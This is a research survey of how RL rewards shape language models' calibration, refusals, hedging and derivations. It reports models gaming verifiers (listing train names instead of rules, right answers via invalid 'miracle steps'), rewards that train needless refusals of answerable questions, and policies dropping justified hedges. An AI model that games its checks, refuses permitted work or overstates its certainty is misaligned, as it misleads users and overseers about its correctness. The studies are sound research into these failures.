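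Right-or-wrong rewards left overconfidence uncorrected in three models that Damani and colleagues tested, but clearly worsened out-of-domain calibration in only one. This is a narrower finding than their claim that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. In the model that got worse, the base version was already badly overconfident. Training lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA because more of its confident answers were now right. Out of domain, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In further runs on HotpotQA, the out-of-domain error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and moved only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B.

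The policies trained with the right-or-wrong reward never stated a confidence during training, so there were none for training to select among, and the covariance rule makes no direct prediction about them. The researchers obtained confidences afterwards by adding a sentence that asked for a number from 0 to 100. Any change in stated confidence must have come through parameters that also affect other parts of the output.

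The late request for a confidence number explains little of the gap, because the reward affected the error much more than written reflection did. When the researchers had the policy trained on right-or-wrong rewards write an analysis of its uncertainty first, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR policy to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09.

Confidence estimates can also be improved without changing the reward. Damani and colleagues kept the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward and trained a second model of the same size to predict whether its answers were correct. This gave an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 out of domain, close to RLCR's results, but it requires running two large models. RLCR's own average error out of domain, 0.21, is still large in absolute terms. When the researchers sampled several incompatible answers to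 one question, the RLCR policy's confidences often added up to more than 1.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, extended the RLCR reward. Their policy states two confidences, *q* for its answer and *s* for the reasoning that led to it. The reward subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

λ₁(*q* − *s*)² if the answer is right, and λ₂*s*² if it is wrong,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. A right answer earns less if the policy is much more confident in the answer than in the reasoning, and a wrong answer earns less the more the policy trusted its reasoning.

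Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on six mathematical benchmarks, including competition problems, and six benchmarks of other kinds. With Qwen2.5-7B, the new reward lowered the calibration error from 0.22 under RLCR to 0.18 in domain, and from 0.20 to 0.16 out of domain. In-domain accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for the right-or-wrong reward. With Qwen3-8B, the calibration error fell from 0.16 to 0.15 in domain and from 0.22 to 0.17 out of domain.

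RLCR can lower accuracy, as it did for the third model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's in-domain accuracy was 59.5% with the right-or-wrong reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with the new reward. This is consistent with the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the policy that earns the most reward. A real training run can stop well short of that policy, and learning two things at once may slow it down.

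Unlike RLCR, the new reward has the side effect of favouring understatement. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and the policy has a 60% chance of being right, it earns the most by stating an answer confidence of about 48%. This understatement lowers the calibration error of a policy that is otherwise overconfident, but it can't fully explain the improvement. With only the penalty on wrong answers, the policy again earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right, and in Lee and Lee's test of that version the out-of-domain calibration error was 0.15, slightly lower than with both terms. The term for right answers mainly improved accuracy.

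The verifier still checks only the final answer. Nothing in the reward compares *s* with the validity of the reasoning, and with the penalty on wrong answers alone, the policy would maximize its reward by always setting *s* to zero. Lee and Lee report that confidence in the reasoning became better calibrated, but they used a language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that such judgments contain errors. Most of their experiments also use Qwen models.

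### Refusing questions that have no answer

When a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the right response is to refuse. Shi and colleagues studied how right-or-wrong training affects such refusals. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making a quantity vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers starting with 1, and the task is to find that number from the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has more than one possible answer. A policy with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

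The researchers used proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO, to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. In ordinary training, all the problems were answerable, and this refusal earned 0, like a wrong answer. The researchers then measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions: math word problems that people had labeled unanswerable (UMWP), factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and 246 problems that the researchers had altered and people had checked.

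Refusals fell on all three sets after training, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, the models tried to answer most of the unanswerable questions, with refusal rates between 0 and about 20% when averaged over the three sets.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal earned the reward. The table gives the refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

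| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. For the others, 10% was enough, even though two of the authors found faults in about 13% of a sample of o3-mini's alterations.

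Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since training on mathematics also raised refusals on factual questions. The evidence is incomplete because they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, and reported accuracy on them but not how often the policy refused. A policy that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions might recognise them as unanswerable, or it might refuse most factual questions, including answerable ones.

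The reward can encourage needless refusals. If a share *u* of the problems is unanswerable and a policy can't tell which ones, refusing earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*p*, where *p* is the policy's chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. With 10% of problems unanswerable, refusing earns more when *p* is below 11%. With 30%, the threshold is 43%, and with 50%, refusing always earns at least as much as answering. Real policies can partly tell the two kinds of problem apart, but accuracy often fell as the unanswerable share rose. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with about 55% after ordinary training. Even at 10%, the three larger models lost between 3 and 8 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10.

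### The price of needless refusals

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured refusals on both kinds of question and put a price on needless ones. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples of reasoning, answers and refusals that DeepSeek-V3 had written. Then they trained it by GRPO on a mixture from the dataset of Shi and colleagues, with about 30% unanswerable problems. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal −1. On an unanswerable problem, a refusal earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the policy also explained correctly what information was missing. A small language model compared the explanation with a reference. (Every response could also earn a point for its format.)

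The penalty of −1 removes the incentive for blanket refusal. If 30% of problems are unanswerable, a policy that can't tell them from answerable ones would average a negative reward by refusing every problem (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4), even if all its explanations were right. Without the penalty, it would gain by refusing any problem on which its chance of success was below 43%. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained without the penalty refused 36.2% of the answerable questions in the test set and answered 46.1% correctly. With the penalty, it refused 20.4% and answered 57.2% correctly.

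However, the same penalty encourages guessing when a problem has an answer that the policy cannot find. Responding that it cannot solve the problem earns −1, while a wrong guess earns 0. The policy learns to detect missing information in the question, but it now has an even stronger incentive to guess when it lacks the ability to answer.

On the researchers' test set of about 2,900 questions, the original 3-billion-parameter model refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and 18.8% of the answerable ones, which is worse than refusing at random. After training, it refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and 20.4% of the answerable ones. The share of unanswerable questions on which it refused and correctly explained what was missing rose from 0.6% to 55.1%, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini.

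This training raised accuracy on answerable questions from the original model's 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues say it preserved performance. A stricter comparison is with the same training without any unanswerable questions, which reached 67.5% and produced a policy that refused almost nothing, answerable or not. The policy that learned to refuse was about 10 percentage points less accurate than that one. If the two policies were otherwise equally able, about half of the needless refusals replaced answers that would have been right.

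Prompting alone produced part of the gain. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original 3-billion-parameter model refused 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and 23.2% of the answerable ones. The model could therefore already recognise many unanswerable questions, but it seldom refused them without the examples.

The researchers also tested much larger models. DeepSeek-V3 refused 58.4% of the unanswerable questions and 10.9% of the answerable ones, a gap of 47.5 points. The trained small model refused more often, but its gap was almost the same, at 47.7 points, so it did not separate the two kinds of question any better. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained model as V3, refused fewer unanswerable questions than V3 on all three test sets. On Abstain-QA, for example, R1 refused 9.1% and V3 refused 31.2%. This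 is consistent with right-or-wrong training discouraging refusal in large models too, but the two models also differ in the rest of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

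## Hedged wording under reward models and judges

An answer checker gives the same score to "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". A reward model reads the whole response, so its score can depend on the hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues traced this dependence from human annotators to finished models in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They call expressions of certainty strengtheners ("I'm 100% certain it's") and expressions of doubt weakeners ("I think it's"). They call an answer that contains neither a plain statement.

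### From annotators to the policy

The researchers audited a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it 183 questions and answers about capital cities, using 30 wordings that language models often produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. The paper describes the response only as a phrase such as "I think it's" and does not specify whether a city name followed. Either way, the test varied the wording but not the correctness, so it shows that the reward model penalizes doubt, but not whether it penalizes justified doubt less.

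In the usual design, a gap of *d* between two scores means that the reward model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people will choose the higher-scoring response. The gap of 5.89 between plain statements and weakeners corresponds to more than 99%. The human choices used to train the model were far less one-sided. In its four preference datasets, Zhou and colleagues found weakeners in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The annotators therefore had a small bias against weakeners and none in favour of strengtheners. The reward model's scores follow the same order with a much wider gap, though the test phrases were probably unlike most of its training texts.

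Annotators' bias against hedged wording can pass to the policy because no label records why someone chose a response. The reward model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected texts, including the wording. During reinforcement learning, if two answers are equally correct and only one is hedged, the unhedged one gets the higher advantage, and hedges become rarer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites another reason annotators favor assertive text: they notice fewer factual errors in it.

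Zhou and colleagues looked for the effect on policies by comparing released models at different stages of training. The early GPT-3 models without reinforcement learning used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the version trained on human feedback did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but its developers had added supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Nobody in this study trained a policy against the audited reward model, so the evidence about the reward model and the evidence about policies come from different systems.

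Hedges would probably become rarer even under a perfect answer checker. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so rewarding correct answers also favors unhedged ones. A reward model biased against hedging adds to this decline. Hedges were also too rare to serve as a warning, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had none.

An answer can mislead readers without claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened with an expression of certainty, and looked up about 90% of the answers that opened with a hedge. A policy that drops its hedges therefore gains most of the trust it would gain by claiming to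 be sure.

### Judges that have the right answer

A lower score for a hedge may be defensible in open conversation, where a hesitant answer can be less useful, but not when a judge only has to decide whether a response agrees with a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this second case called EMBER, which contains 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already labelled right or wrong. GPT-4o added strengtheners or weakeners to each answer, and human annotators checked the results. The table gives the share of answers that each judge accepted in the half of the benchmark that GPT-4 wrote.

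| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Llama-3-8B accepted unhedged wrong answers more often than hedged right ones. If acceptance were the reward, a policy would gain 47 percentage points by dropping the hedge from a right answer and 40 points by dropping it from a wrong one. A reward for warranted doubt would instead be higher for wrong answers that kept the hedge. With GPT-4o as the judge, dropping the hedge also increases the reward in both cases, but being right increases it much more.

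The EMBER paper concludes that larger judges are less sensitive to wording. The two Llama models support this, since the smaller lost 47 points on hedged right answers and the larger lost 3. The GPT models fit less well, because GPT-4o lost 19 points and the older GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5, though OpenAI has not published their sizes. The loss also depends on the task. In a second test, each judge had to pick the correct one of two responses to an instruction. Hedging the correct response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%, but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%.

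Hedging barely affected the nine people who graded a sample of 100 EMBER answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. This is consistent with the bias in the preference data, because these graders compared each answer with a reference, whereas preference annotators say which response they like better, and a hedge can reasonably affect that choice. The difference suggests that developers could reduce the bias in the preference data by asking annotators about correctness separately.

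### Retests in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested the OpenAssistant model along with four newer reward models that rank near the top of a standard leaderboard. They reasoned that a sound reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models instead tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

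The researchers could remove much of this penalty without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* of length 1. They then replaced the activation *h* of each response with

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *p*. Afterwards, each model tended to score the plain version higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models apparently had some information about when doubt was justified, but a general penalty on hedges had hidden it. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

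The same method was less dependable for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether that model could identify the right answer. At full strength, the repair raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the model that started out best. They did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether a repaired reward model would preserve useful hedges during reinforcement learning.

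*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, of eighteen judges and reward models. A language model rewrote pairs of responses that people had ranked, making the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of the verdicts it had got right before this change, OpenAI's o4-mini 10.3%, and Prometheus-7B, a model fine-tuned for grading, 68.4%. Three of the four judges fine-tuned for grading reversed more than 40%. Two recent reward models from the Skywork series reversed 6% to 7%, compared with about 22% for an earlier one.

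The lowest of these figures may be mostly noise. The measure counts only verdicts that turn from right to wrong, and a judge can change its verdict for no systematic reason. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

The bias persists in the 2026 tests, but its size varies greatly, and good training data seem to reduce it. The two recent Skywork models were also among the five that preferred unhedged wrong answers in the study by Fein and colleagues. The effect may be stronger there because the answers in that study were single short sentences, so a hedge made up much of the text. The newest judges in the broader test date from 2025. *BiasReducer* and *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, both from autumn 2026, still include a preference for confident wording among the biases they try to reduce.

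### What the hedging words convey

A reward model without this bias would not train hedges out of the policy, but hedges help readers only if the policy uses them consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether words such as "probably" correspond to a stable level of confidence inside a model, even if human readers would assume a different level. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and told each model to hedge when it was uncertain.

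To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled more responses to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They defined the confidence behind a phrase as the average over all sentences containing it. On new questions from the same dataset, this average differed from the confidence in individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The same phrase can accompany high confidence in one subject and much lower confidence in another.

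The phrases also lay close together on the confidence scale. Most models ranked them in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. For such a model, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording. These confidence estimates measure agreement between samples, not accuracy, so a model that always repeats the same mistake would count as confident.

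Verbal hedges are hard to reward because a verifier can't compare a word like "probably" with the outcome until someone decides which probability it stands for. RLCR avoids this by comparing a stated probability with the outcome.

### A reward under which answers disappeared

Training can also produce a policy that commits itself too little. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Their reward was a formula that they wrote by hand:

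*r* = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words,

with each count expressed in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. Nothing in it depends on whether the response is right or even contains an answer.

Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps, the average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Over the full run, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The whole loss came from a drop in the share of responses with a readable "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", from 90.0% to 10.9%. About 66% of the readable answers were right after training, compared with 56% before, but there were only about 35 of them.

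Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that never committing to an answer is optimal under the formula. The proof assumes that an answer line changes none of the three counts, so a long response earns the same with or without one. Abstaining earns more only when compared with policies that sometimes reply briefly. The formula therefore favours length and legal language, not vagueness. Many responses may simply have run out of room before the answer, since the prompt asked for it at the end, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the training logs show an average of 250 in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to answer, and that a test with a higher limit could.

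The reward models in the earlier studies penalise the hedge itself. The legal formula has no term for hedges, and the answer line disappeared because it competed for tokens with text that earned reward. The opposite results are therefore compatible, and the legal experiment is not evidence that its reward favours expressions of doubt. Sahoo and Shenk did not measure hedged wording. It could have increased as a side effect, because *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that models write more when they are unsure, partly by adding qualifications.

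Neither kind of reward depends on whether the policy has reason to doubt its answer, so reversing the sign would not fix the problem. A fixed bonus for hedges would replace overconfidence with empty qualifications, which some rubric judges already credit. The bonus would have to depend on correctness, so that a hedge raises the reward of a wrong answer and lowers that of a right one. The legal formula needs a substantial reward for correctness before hedging matters. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0, so by Sahoo and Shenk's estimate a right answer would have to earn more than 2 extra points before a brief reply could score as well as a long one that never answers.

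## Correct answers without a valid derivation

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often right answers rest on invalid derivations. The researchers used AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 other problems with a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer.

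The researchers then measured standard Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts ends in the right answer, and verified Pass@N, which also requires Gemini-2.5-Pro to find no flaw in that attempt's derivation. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the standard score was 57.9% and the verified score 26.7%, so for almost a third of the problems the policy found the right answer but never with a derivation that Gemini accepted. The standard score kept rising as N grew, while the verified score levelled off at around 64 attempts.

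In a comparison with human reviewers, Gemini judged single solutions strictly, accepting only 9 of 304 that the reviewers considered flawed and rejecting 93 of 555 that they considered sound. With 1,024 attempts, wrong acceptances could matter more than wrong rejections, even though they are rarer, because one is enough to count a problem as solved. If Gemini accepted 3% of flawed solutions at random, a problem with 50 flawed solutions would have a 78% chance of being wrongly counted as solved. The verified score would then have kept rising with N, but it levelled off, which suggests that such mistakes were uncommon.

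### How flawed solutions reach the right answer

Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics reviewed the policy's solutions to 170 problems from AIME and three other sets. They started from categories that Gemini had drafted and settled on six kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | What happens in the solution | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | It divides by *x*, for example, without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
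| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | It tests a few cases and claims a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right expression appears after confused or invalid steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | It assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
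| Outcome irrelevance | It contains an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A solution that doesn't rule out *x* = 0 is often easy to repair, but one with a miracle step is missing the main part of the argument.

One solution contained three of the six. The problem asks for all pairs of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfy a given equation. The policy tried two pairs, which failed, and then wrote down the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the equation only for *n* = 1. Its argument that no other pair works contained a miscalculation, which didn't affect the answer.

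Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from memory. They had the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer 83% of the time for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems on which its reasoning had other flaws. Sixty-four different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model may have seen some of the problems with their answers during pretraining, or it may have picked up cues that narrow down the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the link with memorization is only a correlation.

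Larger models made similar errors. The researchers selected 32 problems on which every right answer from the small policy had a flawed derivation, and people graded the solutions of four leading models of September 2025. They found flaws in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. On one problem, GPT-5 ignored the case of a zero denominator. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were selected. o4-mini also often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to assess.

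### A reward for derivations

To reward the derivation, Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Unlike rubrics for open-ended tasks, these are for problems with a definite answer, and their criteria target the six kinds of flaw. A rubric might require the solution to state that a denominator isn't zero, or to prove a pattern rather than just illustrate it, but it must accept any valid method. Gemini used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict these scores. They then replaced the answer checker with this rubric reward model and kept all other settings the same.

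The rubric reward model detected flawed solutions better than two alternatives. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.69. A general process reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.38, and Qwen3-4B reached 0.55 when the researchers gave it the list of flaws and asked whether a solution contained any. Still, 17.6% of the solutions the rubric reward model gave full marks were flawed.

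On AIME 2024, training with the new reward raised the verified score at 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. The standard score also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the gap between the two shrank only from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points.

The kinds of flaw changed more clearly. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. One geometry problem shows why the last number could rise. The task is to find where a point started if it ends at (−7, −1) after six rounds of the same three moves: reflect it in the *x*-axis, move it up by 2, and reflect it in the *y*-axis. The policy trained on final answers reversed the moves one at a time but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was right by luck, because the point returns to its old position every two rounds. The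 policy trained with the rubric reward proved that two rounds cancel out, which settles the problem, and then made a slip in an unnecessary final check. Its solution therefore also counts as flawed, even though it contains a valid proof.

These counts leave out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they can't show whether training increased flaws that the rubric fails to penalize. One would expect such an increase in a policy trained on the rubric. The human review used to test Gemini included these solutions. It found flawed derivations in 38% of the right answers from the policy trained on final answers, compared with 33% for the policy trained with the rubric reward. That is a much smaller improvement than the counts suggest, though the second policy also solved more problems, and the additional ones were probably harder. Neither comparison includes the base model,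 so the study doesn't show whether training on final answers had made invalid derivations more common.

### Verifiers that read the derivation

The rubric reward works only as well as the model that applies it. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing verifiers catch flawed derivations. The researchers started with more than 7 million problems from university textbooks and exams in mathematics, science and engineering. Models removed unclear problems and doubtful reference answers, and various reasoning models then wrote solutions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each solution eight times, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts were split. Eighteen experts labeled the remaining 2,530 solutions twice, first for the final answer and then for the answer and derivation together.

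The table gives the share of verdicts that matched each label. The last column shows how many solutions the verifier rejected among those with a right answer but a flawed derivation.

| Verifier | Answer alone | Answer and derivation | Flawed derivations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.7% | 65.9% | not reported |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained to check answers) | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
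| SCI-Verifier-4B (trained to check answers) | 88.2% | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% | not reported |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.5% | 88.6% | not reported |

CompassVerifier agreed with the experts on final answers almost as often as GPT-OSS-120B did, but it caught only about a tenth as many flawed derivations. The set contains only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B's own verdicts had varied, so GPT-OSS-120B may do better on ordinary solutions. People also checked a separate collection of responses to 2,500 prompts and found that 17% of the responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation.

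Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested whether checking the derivation during training helps. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, rewarding either every correct answer or only those whose derivations the verifier judged sound. The stricter reward raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for the 8B model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the 14B model. On AIME 2024, it raised the 8B model's score from 21.0% to 29.6%. When the smaller GPT-OSS-20B judged derivations as well as answers, the 8B model averaged 41.3%, compared with 37.1% when GPT-OSS-120B checked only answers.

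The results suggest that rewarding sound derivations helps a policy reach right answers on new problems, as one would expect if sound derivations and right answers are complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. Because all seven benchmarks score only final answers, the results don't show whether the derivations themselves became sounder. In one large exception to the gains, the 14B model's score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6% under the stricter reward.

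### Lists in place of rules

Some tasks ask for the reasoning itself, and a response can pass the verifier without it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe several trains and their cars, label each train as eastbound or westbound, and ask for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier runs the submitted rule and checks whether every train gets the right label. A response that only lists the eastbound trains by name passes this check without giving a rule.

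The researchers distinguished rules from lists by renaming the trains and cars and testing each response again. Colours and other properties stayed the same, so a rule about red cars still worked, while a list of the old names failed. They called a response a shortcut if it passed the first test and failed the second. The second test also detected lists written in the form of rules, such as a GPT-5 response that defined an eastbound train as one containing any of several named cars. It would miss a list that identified each train by a full description of its properties, so the true number of shortcuts could be higher.

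On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, produced 368 shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced 83 at high reasoning effort, 32 at medium and none at low, and the full GPT-5 produced 4. OLMo-3.1 32B, an open model, produced 13. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the Ministral models and the other systems that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR produced none. More than 90% of all shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles.

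Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. But RLVR alone does not explain the differences between models, because OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B were also trained with it and produced no shortcuts. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their comparison of OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, is more informative, though it is based on 13 cases.

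A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one on the original puzzle and the other on the renamed one. For the first copy, scores on the two versions rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzle stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. Rewarding the model on the renamed puzzle removed the incentive to list the trains, and it required neither a reference rule nor a judge.

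### Reward models and the deleted question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models' scores depend on whether a solution answers the question through valid steps, by changing the models' input and comparing the scores. The four models tested predict whether a mathematical solution is correct. Two were process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the other two were an outcome reward model and a process reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B.

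Deleting the question changed the scores the least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them the most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Removing steps from the solution also changed the scores considerably, most of all when only the final answer remained.

The researchers show these changes as distributions, and a second experiment measures their practical effect. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the Llama models chose among 8 solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model.

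| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Wrong question | First half of steps deleted | Second half of steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |

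Selection gained only 2 or 3 percentage points with the Skywork models, and deleting the question reduced that gain by less than half a point. With the Llama models, selection gained 8 to 10 points, and deleting the question reduced the gain by 2 to 3 points. With a wrong question, both Llama models lost the entire gain.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess the coherence of a solution more than its relation to the problem. The models evidently do compare the solution with the question when they have one, since they react to a wrong question. They also manage fairly well without the question, perhaps because a written solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions it uses. The results with deleted steps are more informative about validity. The Llama outcome model kept about 70% of its gain with either half of the derivation missing, so most of its ability to pick right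 answers did not depend on seeing a complete argument. The study did not train a policy against these models, so it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to leave steps out.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Some judges and reward models write reasons before giving a verdict. Like a derivation, these reasons can be wrong even if the verdict is right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this using expert comparisons of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5 broke the experts' explanations into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the length limit". Each judge listed five reasons before its verdict, and another language model matched them one to one with the experts' points. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that it found.

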